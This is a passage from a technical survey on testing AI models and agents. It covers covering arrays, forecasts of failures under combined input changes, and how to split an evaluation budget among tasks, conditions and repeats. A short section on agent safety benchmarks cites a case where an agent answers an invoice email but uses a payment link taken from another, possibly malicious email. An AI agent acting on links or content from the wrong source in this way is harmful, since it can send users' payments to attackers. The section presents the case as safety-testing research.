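For correct answers, the effects are nearly additive, since Gemini leads by one or two points in every row. For supported answers, GPT-5.2 leads by two points with Kanon 2 but trails by nine or ten with the others. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 is more likely to invent facts when the passages are irrelevant. If the answers to the 100 questions are independent, a difference of 11 points between two such gaps has a standard error of about 5 points, so the interaction is plausible but uncertain.

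### Forecasting larger combinations from pairs

If interactions among larger numbers of factors are weak, an evaluator can test simple combinations and predict results for the rest. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) did this for four image-recognition models and one language model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. It varied the inputs, for example by changing an image's brightness or adding typos to a sentence. Each change had six levels of severity, from 0 (unchanged) to 5.

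Three changes, each with six settings including no change, give 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and forecasts the results for the other 125.

The simplest way to forecast a model's accuracy under combined changes is to multiply its success rates under each change alone. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly after one change and 80% after another, and the changes act independently, it should classify 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% correctly after both. A third change with a success rate of 70% lowers the forecast to 50.4%.

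This rule counts the model's ordinary mistakes more than once. One of the tested models was right 82.2% of the time on unchanged images, so for two changes that had no effect, the rule would give a forecast of 0.822 × 0.822 = 67.6%. Dividing by the success rate on unchanged inputs fixes this. In the two-by-two table of language and distractor, the corrected forecast for Hindi with a related distractor is 0.86 × 0.84 / 0.90 = 80%, but the actual rate was 60%.

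Arif and colleagues propose a test of whether the changes are independent. For every combination of two changes, the evaluator compares the measured success rate r̂ with the forecast r and adds up

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / [r(1 − r)/N],

where N is the number of inputs. Suppose the forecast is 72% and the model gets 680 of 1,000 images right. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the result is 2.8 standard errors too low and contributes about 7.9 to the sum. If the forecast were correct, a single term would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

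The formula treats the forecast as exact, but the forecast comes from measured rates, which have errors, so the true false-alarm rate may not be 5%. With 10,000 images, a one-point departure from the forecast is enough to reject independence, even if it makes no practical difference. Three factors can still interact even if every pair passes the test. Arif and colleagues consider such an interaction unlikely "under realistic scenarios", but this is an assumption about the system.

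They give no results for this test. Their published forecasts come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that group similar combinations and predict the success rate of each group. This method can learn pairwise interactions, but each forecast is an average of results from the simpler tests, so it can't fall below the lowest group average among them. If three severe changes lower the success rate more than any two do, the forecast will be too high.

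The method reduced the number of model runs by roughly 60% to 80%, with an aggregate error under 7%. Skipping the 125 largest combinations cuts the runs by 58%. On four of the five tasks, Arif and colleagues reduced them further by ending a test once the success rate had stabilised. Errors were larger where all three changes were severe, reaching 10.9 points on one task. They also used real three-way results to choose the forest's settings. Someone testing a new system wouldn't have those results and might see larger errors.

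In a separate comparison, training on the simplest combinations gave better forecasts than training on the same number of random ones. This suggests that single changes and pairs contain most of the information about these classifiers' average performance. None of the five was an agent, so errors could not build up over many steps as they can in a customer-service conversation.

### Why a good forecast can miss rare failures

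For the customer-service suite, this approach would mean running the baseline, the 13 combinations that change one factor and the 70 that change two. At 20 tasks per combination, these 84 combinations take 1,680 runs, compared with 23,040 for the full suite, and leave 1,068 combinations to forecast.

Suppose the agent succeeds 85% of the time, except that it always fails when a related distractor, a JSON prompt and long tool descriptions occur together. All three settings differ from the baseline, so none of the 84 combinations contains all of them. A forecast based on these combinations will be 85% for every combination, including those with all three settings.

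The failure affects 64 of the 1,152 combinations, so the true average is 80.3%. The forecast is less than five points too high on average, which would seem acceptable compared with TestifAI's error, but it is wrong by 85 points for every affected customer. Measures such as the share of variance explained have the same weakness. They also average over combinations, so they can be high even when a few predictions are badly wrong.

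Repeating the same 84 combinations would only make the 85% estimate more precise. Arif and colleagues recommend adding a modest number of three-way tests when users suspect larger interactions. If the evaluator picks 20 of the other 1,068 combinations at random, there is a 71% chance that at least one contains the faulty triple. A covering array of strength three is certain to contain the triple, but needs at least 48 rows. If the agent fails on only one of the 1,068 combinations, the 20 random picks have a 2% chance of including it.

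## Covering methods tried on AI models

Researchers have applied covering arrays to language models since 2023. The first studies were small and didn't compare the arrays with the same number of random tests. A 2026 experiment tested every combination of its factors, so its results can show which failures a covering array would have missed.

### First uses on language models, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner applied pairwise testing to the wording of sentences. Each word with synonyms becomes a factor, and the synonyms are its levels. If four words have three choices each, the sentence has 81 versions, but nine of them are enough to cover every pair of choices. They took sentences from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and tried the new versions on T5 and LLaMA. If the synonyms preserve the meaning, the original answer stays correct, so nobody has to label the new sentences.

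Replacing a word with a synonym can easily change a question's meaning. A thesaurus lists "correct" as a synonym of "right", but that substitution would ruin a question about the right bank of a river. Each word choice appears in three of the nine versions, so one bad synonym invalidates a third of the tests.

A year later, Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, used the method to reword programming problems that models might have seen in training. They turned ten of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a well-known benchmark, into templates with blanks and wrote five versions of each. One template, which asks whether any two values in a list are closer than a threshold, has three blanks with three possible fillings each, such as "numbers", "float values" or "measurements". Five versions of this template can include at most 15 of the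 27 pairs of fillings, and covering all of them would take nine versions.

The four models passed between 80% and 98% of the tests on the original problems, and about 4 to 14 percentage points fewer on the new versions. Bradbury and More think the likely reason is that the original problems had leaked. But scores also varied among the five sets of new versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 72% and 96%, and GPT-3.5 did better on two of the sets than on the originals. With only ten problems, failing one completely lowers the score by ten points.

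*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options can appear in 24 orders. A sequence covering array is a list of orders in which any t items appear in every possible relative order. For four options and t = 3, six orders are enough: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. There are 24 ordered triples, such as "A before D before B", and each order contains four of them, so no shorter list would work.

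Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from eight subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They ran each question with its answer options in the original order and in these six orders, which took seven queries per question instead of 24. The share of questions on which the model changed its answer at least once ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. For four subjects, they also ran all 24 orders. In those subjects, testing the six orders was enough to identify between 78% and 100% of the questions on which any order changed the answer.

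Random orders might have done as well. If 6 of the 23 other orders change the answer to a question, six orders picked at random will include at least one of them 88% of the time. The algebra result is weak evidence about the effect of order, because the model got only 21% of those questions right, and a model that guesses will change its answers anyway. The model also sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest looking into arrays that contain each ordering more than once.

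Their array also covers only the relative order of the options, not their positions. Even with the original order added, options A and D never come third and option C never comes second. Earlier studies cited by Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that models prefer certain positions or letters. To test for that, an evaluator could use just four orders, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each option in each position once.

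### Which combinations a dataset contains

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech apply the same counting to data that already exist. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, they are developing methods to measure whether a test environment covers the conditions a system may encounter in use. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets by the combinations that occur in each. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the measure as follows. Let Tₜ be the set of t-way combinations that occur in the deployment data, and Sₜ the set that occurs in the training or test data. Then

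SDCCₜ = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|,

which is the share of combinations in the deployment data that are missing from the other dataset. The letters stand for "set difference combinatorial coverage", but a higher value means worse coverage.

Suppose a month of real conversations with the customer-service agent contains 150 of the 169 pairs of settings, and the 14 one-at-a-time combinations contain 90 of those 150. They miss the other 60, so the measure is 60/150, or 40%. The measure is always zero for the 16-row covering array, which contains all 169 pairs, provided that the suite's factors and levels describe every conversation.

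In this comparison, Cody and colleagues count only combinations that occur in actual data, which avoids an objection to earlier work. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), DeepCT treats a network's neurons as factors and generates inputs until it has covered combinations of their activity. Critics objected that most of the possible combinations don't correspond to natural inputs.

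*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) tests models that recognise aircraft in aerial images. A model trained on images from southern California did worse on images from the north, while a model trained on northern images did not do worse on southern ones. The northern images contained 98% of the southern combinations, but the southern images contained only 88% of the northern ones. The model whose training images had lower coverage was therefore the one that did worse, but with only two regions to compare, there was an even chance of this happening by luck.

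Cody and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images, then rotated these and 1,000 others by 15 to 90 degrees. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and a "region" taken from a second network that places similar images close together. The table gives the share of pairs of factor values in the rotated images that never occur in the upright ones, and the first network's accuracy on images with and without such a pair.

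| Rotation | New pairs | Accuracy, images without a new pair | Accuracy, images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair, so the measure is useful for picking out difficult cases. It does not predict overall accuracy here, which is 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75 degrees, although the share of new pairs is 7% at both. Cody and colleagues report that coverage tracks accuracy, but they instead measure the share of pairs in the upright images that no longer occur in the rotated ones, which rises from 4% to 28%. This relationship disappears without the region factor, because rotation barely changes the other three factors.

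All these measures count a combination as present if it occurs once. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that this suits ordinary software, where one occurrence is enough to trigger a repeatable fault, but not models, which learn from repetition. For example, a single Hindi conversation about banking in the training data may have no effect on the agent. In a pilot study with several simple learning algorithms and one public dataset, they examined the effect of having some combinations occur much more often than others. Performance sometimes rose with the imbalance and sometimes fell, and adding data didn't always remove the effect. The usual measures of a feature's importance didn't predict the effect. Evaluators therefore have no general rule for how many occurrences are enough.

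### An experiment that ran every combination

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, studied models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, neighbouring-key errors, character errors like those in scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capitalisation), each at four strengths. The resulting 20 altered images and 20 altered questions combine into 400 joint versions. With the original and the 40 versions that have only one change, each question has 441 versions. Wan and Wang ran all of them for 1,500 questions on four open-weight models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, which produced 2.6 million responses.

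In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers "Black" when the image is slightly blurred or when the question contains a few scanning errors, but answers "Brown" when both changes are made. It answers correctly under every change applied alone and in all 25 joint versions with both changes at full strength, but fails in four milder versions that combine blur and scanning errors.

Many questions have such hidden failures. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the original and all 40 singly changed versions, but it failed 29% of them in at least one joint version. The share was 26% of 658 questions for Qwen3-VL, 21% of 550 for LLaVA, and 61% of 145 for BLIP-2, the weakest model. But only about 0.5% of the two Qwen models' responses to the joint versions of these questions were wrong. An affected question fails in about seven of its 400 joint versions on average, and more than a fifth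 of the affected questions fail in only one.

Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, and about 90% recurred. They also examined 71 failures that were the only one for their question and confirmed 57 as real. For comparison, they reran some passing responses, and 0.3% to 0.6% became failures. The passing responses all came from questions that already had a failure, so the check doesn't show how many of the other questions would fail on a second run. This could matter because each question has 400 versions. If one correct response in a thousand turned wrong at random, a third of those other questions would have at least one failure.

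### Covering arrays against three other orders

Because Wan and Wang had every result, they could calculate how many of the affected questions an evaluator would have found with only 25 joint tests per question. They compared several ways to choose the tests:

- **Random:** every joint version is equally likely.
- **Covering array:** the tests are the 25 rows of a pairwise array. The result is an average over 64 such arrays.
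- **Strongest first:** tests with both changes at full strength come first.
- **Learned order:** the evaluator counts how often each joint change made the other three models fail on other images, and starts with the most frequent.

| Model | Random | Covering array | Strongest first | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
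| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

For every model, the covering arrays did better than random tests but worse than the strongest-first and learned orders. The learned order led strongest-first by about 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval 8 to 22) and 13 for Qwen3-VL (7 to 18). BLIP-2 has few affected questions, so the lead there could be due to chance.

The arrays did worse than strongest-first because they include many mild changes. A 25-row array and the 25 tests with both changes at full strength each cover all 25 pairings of a kind of image change with a kind of text change exactly once. But the array also has to pair every kind of change with every strength, and every image strength with every text strength. On average, only one or two of its rows have both changes at full strength, and about 19 have at least one change at the two mildest strengths. Most of those 19 rows find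 little because mild changes cause fewer failures.

Wan and Wang's pairwise arrays also don't guarantee that every altered image is tested with every altered question. The arrays have four factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. "Slight blur with a few scanning errors" is therefore a combination of four settings, and a pairwise array contains only 25 of the 400 such combinations. If a question fails in just one combination, the array has on average about a 6% chance of including that combination, the same as 25 random tests. The evaluator could instead define two factors, the altered image and the altered question, with 20 levels each. A pairwise array would then include every combination, but it would need all 400 rows.

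The same choice arises in the customer-service suite. "Hindi with a related distractor" is a pair because it combines two factors, language and kind of distractor. If the evaluator added the distractor's length as another factor, "Hindi with a long related distractor" would be a triple, and a pairwise array could miss it. A claim that the suite covers every pair is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of factors.

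Two arrays with identical pair coverage can also find very different numbers of failures. The 64 arrays found between 41% and 61% of Qwen2.5-VL's affected questions, and 47% to 67% of Qwen3-VL's. An evaluator who uses a single array could get a result anywhere in these ranges. Even the best array found slightly fewer affected questions than strongest-first did.

Part of the arrays' lead over random tests comes from spreading the tests across the pairs of changes. A random choice of 25 out of 400 joint versions leaves about nine of the 25 pairs untested. But the comparison may also be biased towards the arrays. Some text edits left short questions unchanged, so about 42% of the 441 versions were duplicates. Wan and Wang skipped duplicates, and when this used up an array's rows, they filled the remaining places with the strongest tests available, so some of the failures credited to the arrays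 probably come from those extra tests.

The learned order did best because the combinations that cause the most failures aren't always the strongest. Blur with neighbouring-key errors caused the most failures in both Qwen models. Tests that paired full-strength image changes with text changes one step weaker found more than half of the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions that the 25 strongest tests had missed. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger text change may alter different letters instead of just adding errors to a weaker one. With ten tests, the learned order found about 70% of the Qwen models' affected questions, and strongest-first found about 30%. With 200, the orders gave similar results.

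Learning such an order from scratch requires collecting the other models' results, which takes 327,000 to 420,000 queries. Screening 300 questions on a new model and running 25 joint tests on those that pass takes only 10,000 to 13,000. The method therefore makes sense for a company that already has complete results from earlier models and wants to test the next one.

All four models are small, and they only gave short answers to questions about images. A larger model may fail less often and in different cases. Wan and Wang set the models to pick the most probable word each time, so results varied little between runs. Results will vary more for a customer-service agent that works through many steps. Nobody has shown that an order learned on one agent works for another.

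### Without a record of past failures

A company testing its first agent has no results from earlier agents to help it decide what to test first. It could start with the strongest changes, but only for factors whose levels differ in strength. A related distractor is probably harder than an unrelated one, and an angry customer harder than a polite one. Languages and service types have no such scale, and guesses about which are harder can be wrong. In Chen's retail experiments, for example, translating company documents from English into Chinese raised one agent's success rate.

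A covering array doesn't depend on such guesses, but it guarantees only that every pair of listed settings appears. Arif and colleagues note that covering arrays are designed for coverage and don't predict how a model will behave.

The evaluator can apply the strongest-first idea by adding just one more row to the array, a 17th that combines the level of each factor that seems hardest: Swahili, banking, a related distractor, JSON, an angry user, long tool descriptions and the relevant document last. The invented agent that fails only when at least six of these seven settings occur together passes the first 16 rows but fails the 17th. If the guesses about difficulty are wrong, the first 16 rows still cover every pair.

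Early results can also guide later tests. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) does this with a search that imitates evolution. It starts with 20 random combinations of features, such as politeness, slang and missing words. One language model turns each combination into a user's message, and another scores the reply. The search then mixes features from the combinations that led to the worst replies, changes a few at random, and repeats. The paper compares this search with random combinations and with a method based on covering 4-way combinations, in safety tests of six models and navigation tests of two in-car assistants, one of them a BMW system. The navigation tests have over 11 million possible combinations.

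The search found on average about 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, while 4-way coverage generally did about as well as random testing. In ordinary software, too, the choice between covering arrays and random tests matters little when failures are common, as they were here. Even GPT-5-chat, the most robust model, failed in about a quarter of the search's tests.

Counting failures favours a method that keeps returning to the same weakness, so Sorokin and colleagues also grouped similar failures. In safety tests on four of the six models, the search found failures in 79% to 86% of the groups, compared with 88% to 92% for 4-way coverage and random testing. On GPT-5-chat the search was slightly ahead, with 98% against 96%. The search suits a company that wants many examples of failure, but spreading tests out may work better for learning how many different things can go wrong.

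### Gaps in agent safety benchmarks

Wan and Wang could measure what a passing suite had missed because they had run all 400 joint versions. Nobody can run every situation in which an agent might do something unsafe with its tools. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, estimate the gaps in safety benchmarks in another way, with a system called SafeAudit. It works in four steps:

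1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user might set off, and ways in which each could go wrong. It then writes concrete cases with different users and requests, 500 for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
2. Another step turns each case in an existing benchmark into a short safety rule that would have prevented the unsafe action, and keeps a small set of rules that together cover the benchmark.
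3. The system adds these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, reruns the new cases that are still unsafe, and removes any that have become safe.
4. The cases left at the end count as not covered by the benchmark.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 13% to 78% of the new cases remained, depending on the environment. Chen and colleagues summarise their results as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered, but the figure was below 20% for each of the three agents they tried in all four environments from the AgentHarm benchmark. The share remaining grew as they generated more cases, then levelled off. They don't claim to have found every unsafe situation, since the number of possible ones is unlimited.

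The share of cases left depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In the email environment, 10% of cases remained with GPT-5 and 45% with Qwen3-32B. A weaker agent may ignore a rule that does apply, and the method then counts the case as a gap in the benchmark. Random variation lowers the share, because a case is removed the first time it passes. A case on which the agent acts unsafely in 80% of runs, regardless of the rules, has an 11% chance of remaining after ten rounds.

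SafeAudit doesn't use a covering array or a fixed list of factors, so its results can't show what share of possible situations has been tested. But it can find problems that no list included. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious one.

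The evaluator of the customer-service suite could use such a discovery to add an eighth factor for whether the conversation history contains a second, irrelevant payment link. The 16-row array can accommodate this factor without an extra row.

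## Dividing a budget among combinations, tasks and repeats

A covering array or factorial design determines which combinations to run. The evaluator still has to choose how many tasks to run under each combination and how many times to run each task. The total number of runs is the product of these two numbers and the number of combinations. Suppose the company has a budget for 600 runs of its customer-service agent. The best way to divide them depends on how much the results vary and where the variation comes from.

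### Enough runs to notice a problem

Suppose an agent fails 30% of runs with one combination of parameter values and passes all other runs. The chance that n independent runs with that combination all pass is 0.7ⁿ. This is 5.8% for eight runs and 4.0% for nine, so the evaluator needs nine runs to keep the risk of missing the problem below 5%.

When a combination gets nine runs, it matters whether they are nine repeats of one task or single runs of nine tasks. If the combination breaks 30% of tasks every time and never affects the rest, repeating one randomly chosen task misses the problem 70% of the time, however many repeats there are. Single runs of nine randomly chosen tasks miss it 4% of the time, whether the combination always breaks 30% of tasks or makes every task fail on 30% of runs.

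Real agents can be close to this extreme. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10, so only 35 tasks had mixed results.

Nine runs are enough only if other failures are rare. If the agent fails a fifth of the time anyway, one more failure means little, and the evaluator has to compare success rates. To detect a fall from 80% to 60%, the usual approximation for the number of independent runs at each level is

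n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 79.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting a fall to 70% takes 291 runs per level. Comparing one measured rate with a fixed requirement, as in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, takes fewer runs. If the company requires 80% and wants to detect that Hindi conversations reach only 60%, 36 Hindi runs are enough.

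### Why interactions take more runs

In a balanced design with N runs, each with variance σ², a main effect has variance 4σ²/N. An interaction between two factors involves four averages, each from N/4 runs and so each with variance 4σ²/N. The difference of differences adds or subtracts all four, which gives 16σ²/N. Its standard error is therefore twice that of a main effect. (Halving the interaction halves the standard error too, but also the effect to be detected.)

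In the two-by-two table of language and distractor, the average variance of a run is 0.146. Detecting the distractor's 14-point main effect with 80% probability takes about 235 independent runs, and detecting the 20-point difference of differences with the same probability takes about 460.

Most interactions are probably smaller than that. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, assumes that an interaction is half the size of a main effect. Its standard error is twice as large, which multiplies the required runs by four, and halving the effect multiplies them by four again. Estimating a 7-point interaction in the customer-service suite would therefore take about 3,750 runs, so a company with 600 can look only for large interactions.

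### Variance components

These calculations treat all runs as independent, but two runs of the same hard task will tend to fail together. Variance components take this into account by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. Here are invented values for the customer-service suite, where a condition means one combination of settings:

- **Task, 0.10:** some tasks are harder than others under every condition.
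- **Condition, 0.01:** some conditions are harder for all tasks. The standard deviation is √0.01, or 10 points.
- **Task × condition, 0.02:** a condition may hurt one task and not another.
- **Repeat, 0.08:** the same task under the same condition can pass once and fail the next time.

They add up to 0.21, the variance of a pass/fail result with an average success rate of 70%.

If the evaluator runs T tasks under each of C conditions, R times each, the variance of the overall average is

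0.10/T + 0.01/C + 0.02/(TC) + 0.08/(TCR).

Each variance component shrinks only as the number of separate draws from its source grows. The table applies the formula to three ways of dividing the budget, the third of which uses 592 runs. The middle columns show each source's contribution to the variance, in ten-thousandths.

| Tasks × conditions × repeats | Task | Condition | Task × condition | Repeat | Standard error |
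|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 6 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.106 |
| 100 × 6 × 1 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.053 |
| 37 × 16 × 1 | 27.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.059 |

Replacing six repeats with six conditions halves the standard error without adding runs. The repeat component is large for a single run, but it averages out over all the runs in the budget, so it contributes almost nothing in any of the three designs. With one condition, even an unlimited number of tasks would lower the standard error only from 0.106 to 0.100.

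Precision changes little near the optimum. About 75 tasks under eight conditions would be best, at 0.052, but that is barely better than the second row. The third row has enough conditions for the 16-row covering array, so the evaluator can cover every pair of settings and lose less than one percentage point of precision.

### Tasks before repeats

For a fixed budget of runs, using more tasks generally gives a more precise average than repeating each task more often. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of an average as the task component divided by the number of tasks, plus the repeat component divided by the total number of runs. The budget fixes the second term, so only adding tasks can lower the variance. If the task component is five times the repeat component, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than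 ten tasks with 40 runs each.

How much this helps depends on the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two search agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the hardest level, differences between questions explained 30% of the variance for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-5. Differences between repeated runs of the same question accounted for the rest.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the rule by using nearly the same number of tokens in three different ways. They compared two methods an agent can use to plan web searches before a model reads the results and answers.

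| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, but Ning and colleagues could not tell whether it gives more precision per dollar than the design with five answers. The design with the most questions needs more than twice as many search requests, and repeated answers benefit from discounts for text the model has already processed.

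Repeats make sense once there are no more tasks to add. Wiedmann and colleagues, who had only four tasks, found that comparing agent configurations took about five runs each. Estimating the repeat component also requires a few repeats. Each repeat must produce a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a service between the researcher and the models initially answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a stored copy of the first reply, which would have made the models look perfectly consistent to anyone who overlooked it.

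### When more tasks stop helping

Anand's main subject is benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. More test items can't remove a judge's preference for particular systems, just as more tasks can't remove the condition term from the formula above. Reliability here means the share of the variance in systems' scores that reflects lasting differences between the systems. With one judge and unlimited items it approaches

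system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance).

This ceiling is just under 0.80 for MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, and between 0.83 and 0.93 for three other sets, when the possible judges are six current models. The number of items required rises steeply as the target reliability approaches the ceiling. On MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, one judge needs 77 items to reach a reliability of 0.75 and cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items. Two judges need 30 items to reach 0.75.

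Changing the question judges are asked can raise the ceiling more cheaply than adding judges. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to present each pair in both orders.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find the same limit in agent benchmarks, where the obstacle is the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. The pattern follows from the formula, but these figures are projections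 from a fitted model, and each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate precisely how much scaffolds matter.

### Using a pilot to divide the budget

To apply the formula, the evaluator needs estimates of the components. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends getting them from a small pilot that crosses the factors that vary in deployment. The following shares come from two benchmarks: AILuminate, which tests whether models give unsafe answers, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. They are shares of the variance of the average score, so they already reflect how many items, prompts and judges Messing used.

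| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Judge | 43.8% | no judge |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | no judge |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | no judge |
| Item × tested model | not separated | 10.5% |
| Prompt wording and its interactions | see prompt × judge | 2.7% |

More items would therefore help most on MMLU, and more judges on AILuminate. Messing projected the precision of 360 designs for AILuminate. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full factorial, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%.

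On MMLU, Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a division guided by the pilot. Asking each question once did well until the questions ran out, after which its error could not fall further. The guided design used the remaining calls on other prompt wordings, and at larger budgets it had half the error of asking each question once. Most of its advantage over that method therefore came from these additional calls.

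A single faulty variant can ruin such a pilot. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that did not ask for a letter, which led to many cut-off answers. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share from 2.7% to 70%, and the evaluator would have allocated the budget to prompt wording.

Small pilots also give poor estimates. When Ning and colleagues ran five searches per question instead of two on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to questions fell from 70% to 32%, and the share due to searches rose from 17% to 55%. A component is especially hard to estimate when its factor has few levels. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated ratings, estimates the variance between three models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The evaluator should try several plausible values and prefer a design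 that does reasonably well for all of them. With the 600 runs, for instance, 100 × 6 × 1 is better than 100 × 1 × 6 unless the condition and task × condition components are both zero.

### What the average is supposed to describe

The terms in a standard error depend on which accuracy is being estimated. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the tasks in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the rate on all tasks of that kind. If only the benchmark's tasks matter, their difficulty isn't a source of error, so the standard error has no task term.

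For 100 tasks under six conditions, the standard error is 0.053 if the company wants to generalize to other tasks and conditions. It falls to 0.043 if the company cares only about these 100 tasks but still wants to generalize to other conditions, and to 0.012 if it cares only about these tasks and these six conditions. The smallest figure is appropriate for a regression suite used to check whether the new version does better on exactly these tests, but not for a claim about next month's customers.

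Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy can make intervals too wide or too narrow. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, the usual interval, based on the standard deviation across questions divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Leaderboard intervals are often too narrow for generalized accuracy. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at the command line, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and these intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. When Messing included variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals no longer separated any of the pairs.

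Collecting more data can make a confidence interval more misleading if the interval leaves out a source of variation. In Messing's simulation with language models' ratings of chatbot answers, the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained that average only 78% of the time. Adding comparisons narrowed the intervals around that one judge's ratings, which can differ from the average.

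Treating the suite's conditions as a random sample is a simplification, because the company chose its four languages deliberately and doesn't need to generalize to others. The condition term is still a reasonable warning about the combinations nobody ran.

### Comparing settings on the same tasks

The task component is the largest of the four, but it cancels when the evaluator runs the same tasks under both settings and compares the results task by task. Within one condition, a run has variance 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.20. Pairing by task removes the task component of 0.10, which halves the variance, as doubling the budget would. To detect the fall from 80% to 60%, the evaluator then needs 40 tasks run once at each level instead of 79 independent runs per level.

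Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two models' scores must be for the difference to be significant on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half of them, the scores must differ by 11 points when the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Pairing the two models' results on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

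Wang finds that, after pairing, variation between repeats usually adds more noise than differences between questions, and so recommends averaging over repeats. This advice suits a benchmark with a fixed set of questions. An evaluator who can write more tasks gains at least as much from running new tasks as from repeating old ones, because new tasks average out both kinds of noise.

The analysis has to keep the runs of each task together. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested whether it helps to tell a coding agent how many tokens it has left. It ran the same 136 tasks with the same four random seeds in every cell of its main factorial design, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks with all their runs. Treating the 544 runs in a cell as independent would have ignored that they came from 136 tasks.

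### A plan in two stages

The company wants to know whether any pair of settings causes trouble and, if so, how much. It can use 320 runs to find suspect pairs and 280 to measure their effects.

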